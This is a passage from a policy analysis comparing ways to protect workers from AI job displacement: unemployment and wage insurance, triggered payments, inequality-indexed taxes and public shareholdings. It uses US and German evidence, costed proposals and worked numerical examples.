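The failures of 2020 came mostly from a lack of preparation rather than a lack of savings. The Treasury raised the money easily, but states could not calculate benefits and the government could not tell which firms were in trouble. Building those systems in advance would have fixed much of the targeting problem without any fund or premiums. It would not have prevented the lapse in July, which would have required a law that kept payments going until the labour market recovered. The evidence favours settling who qualifies, how much they get and when payments stop before the loss occurs. It offers much less guidance on whether a government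 needs to collect the money beforehand.

Ganong and colleagues offer another reason to settle these things early. To match the bank records, their model had to assume that households were surprised by changes in benefits even when the dates were public. People who do not plan for the end of a payment in three months are unlikely to buy insurance against losing their work in ten years, so a scheme that relied on them to enrol would miss many.

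### How AI displacement would differ

Pandemic relief was temporary support until the economy recovered. Employers reopened and recalled many of their staff, and the programmes ended within about eighteen months. A translator whose agency has automated her work has no job to return to. If AI cut US pay and benefits by a quarter, $2.3 trillion would replace the loss for only about seven and a half months. Relief on that scale would need permanent taxes.

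Permanent payments might also discourage work more than the $600 supplement did, since the supplement's effect was small partly because it was temporary. How much more would depend on how many jobs remained. If AI had left few jobs, benefits could not keep many people from taking one. If workers could still find jobs at lower pay, generous benefits that stopped when they accepted one would deter more of them.

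A slower shock would make relief easier to target. Congress had days to design the Paycheck Protection Program, but a government that watched AI displace workers over several years could build a system that tracked earnings and paid people according to their losses. It would face less of a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

A slow loss would also be harder to recognise. American employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020. If AI eliminated the same number over ten years, that would be about 180,000 a month, against roughly 1.7 million layoffs in an ordinary month. Much of the loss might come from employers not hiring, which layoff figures don't include. Legislators could argue every year that the economy was merely weak, and the first people to lose their livelihoods would wait the longest for help.

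Even after everyone accepted that AI was displacing workers, officials would struggle to decide who qualified for relief. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warns that insurers could not separate losses caused by closures from those caused by weak demand, and might end up insuring firms against recessions. Separating AI from other causes of a layoff would be harder still, because there is no equivalent of a closure order. Livelihood insurance avoids this problem because it pays when an occupation's income falls, whatever the cause. A government could apply the same rule to relief, but it would then have to pay for losses unrelated to AI.

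## Public insurance of jobs and wages

Congress built its pandemic benefits on top of the compulsory unemployment insurance that every American state has run since the late 1930s. This insurance covers ordinary layoffs, which private insurers do not. Premise 5, that a government can supply cover at a cost below its benefit, is therefore plausible for some lost earnings. Losses from AI would differ if displaced workers never regained their old pay.

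### Unemployment insurance in the United States

Employers pay for the scheme through two payroll taxes. The federal tax is normally 0.6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, or $42, and it mainly funds administration and loans to states. The state tax funds regular benefits. Each state sets its own rates and its own ceiling on taxable pay, which is $7,000 in Florida and more than $70,000 in Washington State.

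States charge higher unemployment insurance tax rates to firms that have laid off more people, which gives employers some reason to avoid layoffs. But AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that states often cap the increase. Florida's usual top rate of 5.4% comes to $378 a year per worker, and firms pay it only for current employees. A Florida firm that replaced 90 of its 100 workers with software would pay at most $3,780 a year, while its former workers could claim up to $297,000.

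To qualify for unemployment insurance, people must have earned enough over about a year and be actively looking for work, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains. The rules generally exclude contractors, the self-employed, people looking for their first job and many part-timers. Recent graduates, whom firms have been hiring more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, therefore mostly don't qualify.

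Unemployment benefits replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a state maximum, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kentucky, Iowa and several other states have shortened the benefit period, which is partly why the share of jobless people who receive benefits is close to a record low.

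The funding falls short in recessions. States are supposed to save in good years, but about three dozen had to borrow from the federal government after the 2008 financial crisis. According to NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million when the pandemic began, almost ten times the previous record. Although Congress paid for the emergency benefits, about twenty states had to borrow again. When a state is slow to repay, the federal government raises its tax on employers there. California's employers paid $126 per worker for 2025 instead of $42.

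A permanent programme extends benefits by up to 13 weeks when unemployment is high, but it suits short recessions better than lasting displacement. Under the basic rule, at least 5% of insured workers must be claiming benefits, and that share must be at least 20% above its average for the same season in the previous two years. If AI pushed the share from 2% to 8% and kept it there, the extra weeks would stop after about two years, because 8% would no longer be an increase. This began to happen after 2008, so Congress let states compare against three years instead of two.

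### A more generous scheme in Germany

Germany's compulsory unemployment insurance replaces 60% of a worker's former take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Benefits last up to a year for most people and up to two years for those aged 58 or older. Employers and employees split a contribution of 2.6% on earnings up to about €100,000 a year. The contribution for a worker earning €50,000 is therefore €1,300 a year, more than three times the most that Florida usually collects per worker.

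One national fund covers the whole country, so a region with many layoffs does not have to borrow as an American state does. By the end of 2019 the fund had saved about €26 billion. The pandemic used up almost all of it, and the federal government covered the remaining costs mainly with grants, so later contributors did not have to repay the whole cost.

Much of that money went on *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, in which an employer cuts hours instead of staff and the fund replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. *Kurzarbeit* is poorly suited to automation because the law requires the shortage of work to be temporary. Ordinary unemployment benefit in Germany is also limited in time, and people who exhaust it rely on means-tested support. A German translator who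 lost her job would have more time to look for work than one in Florida, but no more protection if her new job paid half as much.

### Paying part of the wage gap

Wage insurance covers the loss that remains after a displaced worker finds a job. If she earned w₀ before and earns w₁ now, the scheme pays a share s of the difference:

payment = s × (w₀ − w₁)

With s at one half and no cap, someone whose pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 a year receives $15,000 a year, for a total of $65,000. If she found a job paying $60,000, she would have $70,000 in total. The insurance makes poorly paid jobs more attractive, so she may return to work sooner. It also halves what she gains by holding out for a better-paid job, so she might settle for a poorly paid one and still be earning little when the payments end.

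The United States tried this for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the Labor Department certified that trade had contributed to a layoff, and the workers could then get training and extended unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which did not require training. It paid up to half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with total payments capped at $10,000 to $12,000, depending on the year.

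Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure this option's effects. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people just under 50, who should otherwise have been similar. The comparison was slightly imprecise because eligibility depended on age at re-employment, so someone laid off at 49 could qualify by finding a job after turning 50 (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog). The results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for this.

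Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could make the older group look less willing to work. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues measured the same jump at 50 among workers whose trade assistance applications the government had rejected, and subtracted it.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. Over four years, workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner, as eligible workers spent about 1.26 fewer quarters without a job.

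The study found no sign that wage insurance led workers to accept lower wages. Insured workers were also no more likely to change industry, move house or join a faster-growing firm, and the effect on employment faded to zero after four years. Wage insurance therefore shortened the time between jobs but did not improve workers' longer-term prospects.

The programme also more than paid for itself, even under conservative assumptions, because eligible workers drew less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax. By this evidence, wage insurance easily satisfies premise 5, since workers gained at no net cost to taxpayers.

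Two features of the study limit how far that result extends. Workers under 50 had to train to get extended benefits, which could have kept them out of work longer, although simulations by Hyman and colleagues suggest that the result does not depend on this. Also, only a small fraction of the workforce was eligible. If millions of people had the same insurance, some would take jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have found, so the gain to the country would be smaller than the insured workers' combined gains.

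Earlier trials abroad had weaker results. A Canadian experiment paid 75% of the gap between old and new pay, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and few did. A German scheme paid 50% in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before they started the new job, and hardly anyone took part. Take-up was so low in both that they are better evidence about badly designed entry rules than about wage insurance.

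Congress let the American programme's authority lapse, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new layoffs in July 2022. The best evidence for wage insurance appeared after the programme had closed to newly displaced workers.

### Plans for workers displaced by AI

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has proposed versions of wage insurance since the 1980s. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), he presents a costed plan to protect workers from disruption that AI causes. Earlier, in *Wage insurance* (2016), he suggested paying half of a worker's lost wages, up to $200 a week, so a worker whose weekly pay fell from $800 to $400 would end up with $600.

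*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, a 2005 Brookings paper by Lael Brainard, Robert Litan and Nicholas Warren, proposes wage insurance for full-time workers who permanently lose a job and find another at lower pay. They would receive half of the lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, for two years, regardless of their age or the cause of the layoff. The scheme would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

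That price is based on few claims. At $10,000 each, $3.5 billion pays for 350,000 people at a time. Suppose AI removed ten million jobs, about as many as in the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues modelled, and everyone affected found work that paid at least $20,000 less. If the job losses were spread evenly over ten years, two million people would be receiving payments at any time, at a cost of $20 billion a year. If all the jobs were lost at once, the cost would be $100 billion a year.

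The *AI Disruption Plan* (2026), by Gabe Horwitz and Zach Moller of the think tank Third Way, would pay for similar measures by taxing investors. Its wage insurance would go only to workers over a certain age who had to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Taxing capital gains and dividends more like wages would raise roughly $40 billion a year, and taxing gains that now escape tax when people die would raise about $20 billion more. Together, these taxes would cover the gradual case above but not the sudden one. Taxing investors also fits the missing-market argument better than a payroll tax does, because the people who gain from AI would pay.

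Horwitz and Moller would also widen unemployment insurance, with a national minimum benefit, looser eligibility rules and longer payments when layoffs rise. Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements of this kind since 1980, according to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*. NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, says each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That is about three times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the pandemic payments, though people had fewer places to spend money in 2020.

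In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting workers choose between their state's fund and one run by a union or another certified workers' organisation. The chosen fund would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help with job searches. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would finance it, along with federal subsidies. Unions in Denmark and Sweden already have close ties to subsidised unemployment funds. The plan also aims to rebuild American unions, which now represent about one worker in ten, down from a third in the 1950s.

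The main difficulty would be dividing the money among the union funds. Hertel-Fernandez would have each state transfer enough to cover a fund's benefits. If the state paid the same amount for every member, a fund for translators would run short while a fund for nurses had a surplus. If it covered the full cost of claims, the funds would have little reason to get people back to work quickly. His evidence of public support is a poll by the organisation that published the proposal. At least half of voters in the poll backed the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

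These plans also differ over whether workers must show that AI caused their job loss. Horwitz and Moller's wage insurance would need a test of this kind. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would avoid one by basing eligibility for its training and limited transition aid on labour-market indicators. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance is also evidence against such tests, because workers had to wait for officials to decide whether trade was to blame.

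### From $80,000 to $50,000

The table shows the benefits in two states under current law for a worker who loses a job that pays $80,000, searches for 26 weeks and then accepts one at $50,000. It also shows what the 2005 Brookings design would add.

| Period | Pay lost | Florida | Washington State | Added by the 2005 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks without work | $40,000 | $3,300 | About $19,250 | Nothing |
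| First two years in the new job | $60,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Each later year | $30,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Washington State pays her $770 a week, half of her old wage, after one unpaid week. Florida pays at most about a sixth of her old wage, and its payments stop before she is halfway through her search. The 2005 design would pay her nothing during the search, but would then raise her income from $50,000 to $60,000 for two years. Half of her loss is $15,000 a year, but the cap limits the payment to $10,000.

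If the gap never closed and she worked for another fifteen years, she would lose $450,000 after starting the new job, and the insurance would replace about 4% of it. The same $20,000 would cover a large part of the loss for a worker whose pay recovered within two or three years, so the design makes sense if displacement is a temporary setback.

### Whether public cover keeps people out of work

Michael Solon, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, and Phil Gramm, a former US senator, argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that Congress should not expand the safety net. They say earlier programmes did little for people changing jobs and raised the cost to everyone else, and that such programmes could now idle millions of workers. They also argue that an economy gains from new technology by moving labour quickly to better uses.

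Training programmes provide some of the best evidence for Solon and Gramm's view. Meyers and Besanko's *Adjusting to Automation* reports that only 37% of people who trained under Trade Adjustment Assistance found work in the occupation they had trained for. This suggests that officials were bad at predicting demand, though it doesn't show that training was useless, since some of the others presumably found different jobs. The wage-insurance study also gives Solon and Gramm some support, because workers who had only the older package of training and extended benefits stayed out of work longer than those who could also choose wage insurance.

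But the public scheme in the same study got people back to work faster and saved the government money, which contradicts their broader claim. Ordinary unemployment benefits lengthen job searches, though the temporary $600 supplement of 2020 did so only slightly. How a scheme pays seems to matter more than whether it is public. Benefits that stop when someone takes a job encourage people to wait, which wage insurance avoids by paying people only once they are back at work.

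Solon and Gramm's case also rests on a transition's effect on the whole economy, which can differ from its effect on the workers it displaces. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges. Later generations of young people found other occupations, but the operators who held the jobs when the machines arrived suffered, and total employment figures would not have shown their loss.

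### The next job

All these schemes assume that a displaced worker can find another job. Unemployment insurance requires people to look for one and gives them a fixed number of weeks to do it. Wage insurance starts paying only when they find one. Hertel-Fernandez's union funds would match members with new employers, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes a stronger safety net to support workers "until they find another" job. Horwitz and Moller openly expect AI to follow electricity and the internet, which reorganised work without permanently reducing it.

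The assumption that displaced people can move to other work is reasonable for the next few years, but it fits transformative AI poorly, because such AI could do most of that other work too. In a 2026 policy framework, Anthropic considers futures as extreme as one in which output doubles but wages collapse.

Wage insurance would not cover some of the losses that AI could cause. Without a cap, a worker who used to earn $80,000 would receive $15,000 a year if her new job paid $50,000 and $35,000 if it paid $10,000. If nobody would hire her, she would receive nothing, although her loss would be the largest of the three. The insurance also wouldn't pay people who kept their jobs while AI pushed down their wages. Where jobs existed but paid much less, the payments would encourage more people to compete for those jobs, and employers could respond by lowering wages further.

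The funding would fail at the same time, because payroll taxes pay for unemployment insurance in Florida and Germany. If US pay and benefits fell by a quarter, replacing half the loss would cost about $1.85 trillion a year, more than 500 times the cost of the 2005 design. Paying people whether or not they found work would close the gap in coverage, but it would turn wage insurance into a long-term income.

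## Designs for a large AI shock: triggered payments, automatic taxes and public shares

If an AI shock leaves few jobs, a scheme has to pay people whether or not they return to work, and raise the money from something other than wages. A government could start payments when a published statistic crosses a set level. It could write tax law so that taxes on the richest rise automatically as their share of income grows. Or it could give the public shares in the companies that gain from the shock.

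### Payments that start at a set level

Anthropic, an AI developer, has published one of the fuller plans for triggered payments. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties the US government's response mainly to the unemployment rate, which most people understand and officials measure regularly.

| Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for the public, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
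| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, monthly payments to people who have used them up or cannot find a first job, rules that slow displacement |
| Above any past peak | Lasting income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone, new taxes |

The payments to people who cannot find a first job would reach the young graduates whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out. The top tier differs greatly from insurance because it would pay everyone in it the same amount. A translator who used to earn $80,000 and a cashier who used to earn $30,000 would receive the same payment there, because Anthropic thinks it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to their old wages.

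The unemployment rate could leave out much of the loss. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues model, it rises by only 2 percentage points, because most people who lose work stop looking for it. That would raise the rate from today's 4% to 6%, well short of the middle tier.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes a much bigger shock. In this scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If cognitive workers made up 60% of the labour force and 4% of other workers were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 13%. The US rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 and roughly 25% in 1933, so even this economy would get the help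 designed for a recession.

Pay may also fall before jobs disappear. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economy will change most when AI agents learn to work together. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects the effect to appear in wages before employment. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share as well, but does not say what levels would trigger payments. Average pay per adult, one of the conditions in the specimen claim on pay, would be a better trigger.

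The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether lost jobs will return. This matters because Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short shock could make a lasting one worse by tying people's income more closely to employment.

If 13% of a labour force of 170 million were out of work, basic payments of $2,000 a month each would cost about $530 billion a year, less than 2% of US output. Anthropic would have the government borrow to cover a sudden shock. For a lasting one, it lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but has not yet endorsed any of them. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a suggestion by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to tax AI output sold to people, such as text, while people remain the main consumers, and to tax computing hardware if AI systems start to consume much of what the economy produces.

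### Tax rates that rise with inequality

Robert Shiller, who proposed markets in national income and occupational pay, has also proposed insurance through the tax system. In Gulf Times' *The AI age requires inequality insurance*, he and his co-authors suggest setting taxes on the top 1% each year so that the group's share of after-tax income never rises above its current level. The money would go to everyone else as tax credits. Leaving ordinary taxes aside, if the group's share was s₀ when the rule began and is now s, the rate is

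t = 1 − s₀/s

If the top 1%'s share of income starts at 20% and rises to 25%, the tax rate on the group's income is 20%. The rate is 50% at a share of 40%, and it would be 80% if the group received all income. Shiller and his co-authors concede that rates this high could discourage work, so in extreme cases they would accept partial cover, much like a deductible. The top rates would be higher in practice, because legislators would probably tax only the income above the threshold for joining the top 1%. If a third of the group's income lay below that threshold, taking half of the total would require a rate of 75% on the rest.

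In the 70/30 economy, suppose the owners of AI are the top 1%. After displacement they receive 97.5 out of 150. A 54% tax on that income would return them to their old 30% share, leaving them with 45 and households with 105. This is close to the 101.4 that households would have received under the contract both groups would have signed in complete markets. However, owners receive no premium beforehand, so part of the transfer is redistribution.

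The rule doesn't require anyone to declare an emergency or decide whether AI caused the gap. But it depends on income reported on tax returns. If a founder's shares gain $10 billion and the founder sells none, the gain isn't reported as income, so the top 1%'s measured share of income might hardly change. The rule would also do little if the gains went to the whole top fifth of the population, as they do in most of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios.

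Shiller and his co-authors think a later government would struggle to take away benefits that most voters receive. That protection starts only once the credits are paid, because in an ordinary year nobody receives them.

### Giving the public shares

Public ownership doesn't need a trigger, because dividends rise with profits. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A universal basic income gives everyone cash but no control over capital beyond their vote. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the shares. Alaska's fund pays its returns to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. With either form of ownership, the public keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad.

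It would be difficult for the public to buy a large enough stake. To restore household income to 70 in the 70/30 economy after displacement, the public would need 18% of everything the owners have. That stake pays 5.4 a year before displacement, so at 20 times its yearly income it would cost 108, more than the economy produces in a year.

Existing schemes are tiny by comparison. The US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that becomes about $3,900 in twenty years, whereas a household in Chen's model needs about $150,000 of AI shares to protect itself. Anthropic proposes opening the accounts to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says they can now do only through index funds. This change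 could benefit Anthropic, which is preparing to sell its own shares to the public. The company admits that the accounts would not protect workers displaced soon. It would also let holders withdraw money for retraining or moving house, which would leave less for those who never work again.

A fund's choice of assets also matters. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, to be the scarcest input in a fully automated economy, and its share of income to rise towards 100%. If so, a fund that held only the companies that build AI models could miss most of the gains. Growiec and colleagues conclude that lasting redistribution has to reach income from capital, either through universal basic capital or through a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and grows with it.

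A government could hand out cash instead and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may harm everyone by giving a few people too much power, and small savers cannot invest in private companies. A public fund could buy stakes in those companies. Without such stakes, AI shares are expensive insurance for households.

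### The same events under each design

The table applies the designs to the 70/30 economy. In the first event, one household in four loses all its earnings while output rises to 150. In the second, AI shares lose a quarter of their value and nobody loses work. The third repeats the first, except that all the gains go abroad. The triggered payment replaces half of lost earnings once unemployment passes 10%. The public stake is the one that paid 5.4 a year beforehand.

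| Households' total income | Displacement, gains at home | Share crash, no displacement | Displacement, gains abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 52.5 | 70 | 52.5 |
| Triggered payments | 61.3 if the displaced keep looking for work | 70 | 61.3, if taxpayers can afford it |
| Inequality insurance | 105 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Public shares | 70 | 75.4 while dividends hold, but the stake loses a quarter of its value | 57.9 with domestic shares, 70 with foreign AI shares |

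Taxes work worst in the third event. Funding the triggered payments would take 29% of the income that domestic owners still have. Inequality insurance does little, because the owners' share of national income rises only from 30% to 36% and the rule cannot tax people who live abroad. Foreign shares are the only design in the table that fully covers the loss, assuming their dividends rise as much as owners' income does in the first event. Korinek told the Bank of England in June 2026 that AI's challenge to income distribution is most severe between countries. Countries without a large AI industry therefore have the most to gain from owning shares in AI companies abroad. Anthropic describes a British proposal for an "AI Bond", which would invest in the industry and spread the returns across the country.

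The designs distribute money differently across households, which the totals don't show. If every household started with 70, one that lost all its earnings in the first event would receive 52.5 from inequality insurance, 35 from triggered payments and 17.5 from public shares, because people who kept their jobs receive the same dividends. Public shares work best when AI lowers everyone's pay by a similar amount, and badly when it eliminates some people's earnings.

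The share crash would hurt the government most if it had borrowed to buy the stake, because the debt would remain while the shares lost value. If the crash also caused a recession, triggered payments would start even though AI had displaced nobody. Those payments would be useful in an ordinary recession, but the scheme's budget has to allow for them.

### Evaluations from DeepMind

Two studies from Google DeepMind compare a wider range of policies. In one of them, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for managing disruption from advanced AI. They judge each policy by its effect on people's welfare and resilience, how much agency and democratic power it leaves them, how feasible it is, and whether it would last across different scenarios. Different criteria favour different policies. Longer unemployment benefits are easy to introduce because the system already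 exists, but they don't change who controls the economy. Widespread share ownership is harder to introduce but gives more people some of that control.

A research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under conditions ranging from a mild shock to an economy without human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, centred on a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy. A least-regret strategy is one that never turns out much worse than the best choice for the situation that arises.

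Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax authority. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns E receives

$15,000 − 0.5 × E

A person without earnings gets $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $10,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $30,000. The scheme needs no national trigger and no test of what caused the loss, and it pays people who never had a job. But a worker whose pay drops from $80,000 to $50,000 gets nothing, so the scheme protects people from poverty more than from displacement. An automated system of several agents scored the policies, so the paper's recommendation depends on how well that system can judge policies for an economy nobody has observed.

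### What growth would do for the budget

Every design that pays cash needs tax revenue, and growth might supply less of it than expected. Federal debt is about 101% of US output, and official projections put it at 175% in thirty years. Dynan and colleagues estimate that their harshest scenario would lower the projected figure by 49 percentage points, so debt would still rise to about 126% of output before any extra spending on displaced workers.

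In the harshest case, debt falls by 49 points, no more than in a scenario with half as much extra growth, because all the gains go to capital, which is taxed less. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 10% on ordinary new investment and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits, which gives an overall rate of about 15% after allowing for evasion. Their average rate for the top fifth of households is 25.9%. If the same gains went to a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would fall by 94 points.

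Suppose the government in the 70/30 economy takes 25% of wages and 15% of capital income. Its revenue rises from 22 before displacement to 27.75 afterwards, an increase of about a quarter, while output rises by half. The extra 5.75 would replace about a third of what households lost. Taxing capital income at 25% too would raise revenue to 37.5, which is 15.5 more than before displacement. That would nearly cover the loss if owners did not invest less or move their income abroad.

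Payroll taxes are the most exposed. They bring in about $1.8 trillion a year, largely for pensions and health care for older people. If pay fell by a quarter, the government could lose up to $450 billion a year while claims were rising. Dynan and colleagues expect payroll revenue to fall even without job losses when pay shifts towards high earners, because the Social Security tax applies only to earnings up to a limit, which is $184,500 in 2026. They also consider abolishing payroll taxes to encourage hiring. That would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, but the government would have to replace all of the revenue.

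Much of the projected improvement in the debt may never happen. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, of which 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher tax revenue. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices rather than output. Dynan and colleagues doubt that legislators would let public services and benefits shrink in this way. Any money for displaced workers would have to compete with those services and benefits for funding.

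For lasting job displacement, Dynan and colleagues consider public jobs, subsidies for private ones, earlier retirement and shorter working weeks, as well as a basic income, higher capital taxes and public ownership. They cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost all paid work. As their first choice, 39% picked a guaranteed public job, 31% a monthly payment to every adult and 6% no general help.

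### Whether to wait

Waiting has advantages because nobody knows which of these problems will arise. According to Korinek and colleagues, the median American adult's expectations match a scenario in which AI adds 8% to output by 2030 and cuts cognitive employment by 4%. In their modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. A fund costing more than a year's output would be a very expensive precaution against either scenario, and a permanent scheme might be designed for the wrong kind of shock.

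Legislators can also act later, when they know more. Congress passed its main pandemic relief within weeks, and in Chen's model a 20% tax on owners after the leap is enough to restore households. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people who don't work, and that higher productivity makes this easier. Many countries have unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care, and most Americans have no job at any given time, counting children, retired people and full-time carers.

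This reasoning applies much better to taxes than to shares. A government that waited until after displacement would need a stake paying 17.5 a year to restore households. At 20 times income, that stake would cost 350, compared with 108 beforehand. Inequality insurance and triggered payments, by contrast, cost almost nothing until they start. Uncertainty is therefore a reason not to spend much now, but a weak reason not to pass a rule that takes effect only if needed. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also says that uncertainty about AI does not excuse inaction.

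Acting later also requires Congress to act quickly. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a law can take several years, and that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time. He runs a company whose value depends on rapid progress, which is a reason to discount his forecast. His view that Congress is slow is easier to check, and the 36 short extensions of flood insurance that Congress has passed since 2017 support it.

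Displacement might be sudden, which would make it harder to ignore. AI Frontiers cites research showing that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Congress might then respond quickly but mistake permanent job losses for temporary ones and let the payments expire.

RAND, a research organisation, ran 26 crisis games on advanced AI between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Sytsma and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The games began with a crisis, so they are not evidence of how likely one is, but they do give evidence of how prepared officials feel.

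David Gamage, a tax expert quoted by Anthropic, argues that governments that act first will keep their budgets sound, while those that wait will be short of resources when they most need flexibility. Payroll tax figures support his argument.

Political power could shift as well. Trammell and Ho present the argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed workers, who could organise and strike. If machines did all the work, people who lived on government payments would have no labour to withhold. Owners could stop paying, and voters might be unable to force them to continue. The most extreme remedy Trammell and Ho discuss would give citizens switches to shut down their own machines, in effect restoring the power to strike. They note that this could endanger essential infrastructure, and they use the idea mainly to illustrate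 what direct control would mean.

They also think this argument may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. This is good evidence that transfers don't depend on each recipient's work, but weaker evidence about an economy where a few owners pay for transfers to most people. Today's pensioners were once workers, and most of the workers who support them expect a pension too.

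Shares would give the public a legal claim on profits, but if the state controls the fund that holds them, politicians can still divert the money to other uses. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap. Money in individual accounts would be harder to divert, because a government would have to take property from named people.

Owners also have a reason to settle the terms early. Dynan and colleagues quote Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they do not support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Workers have more power to bargain over those terms while employers still need their labor.
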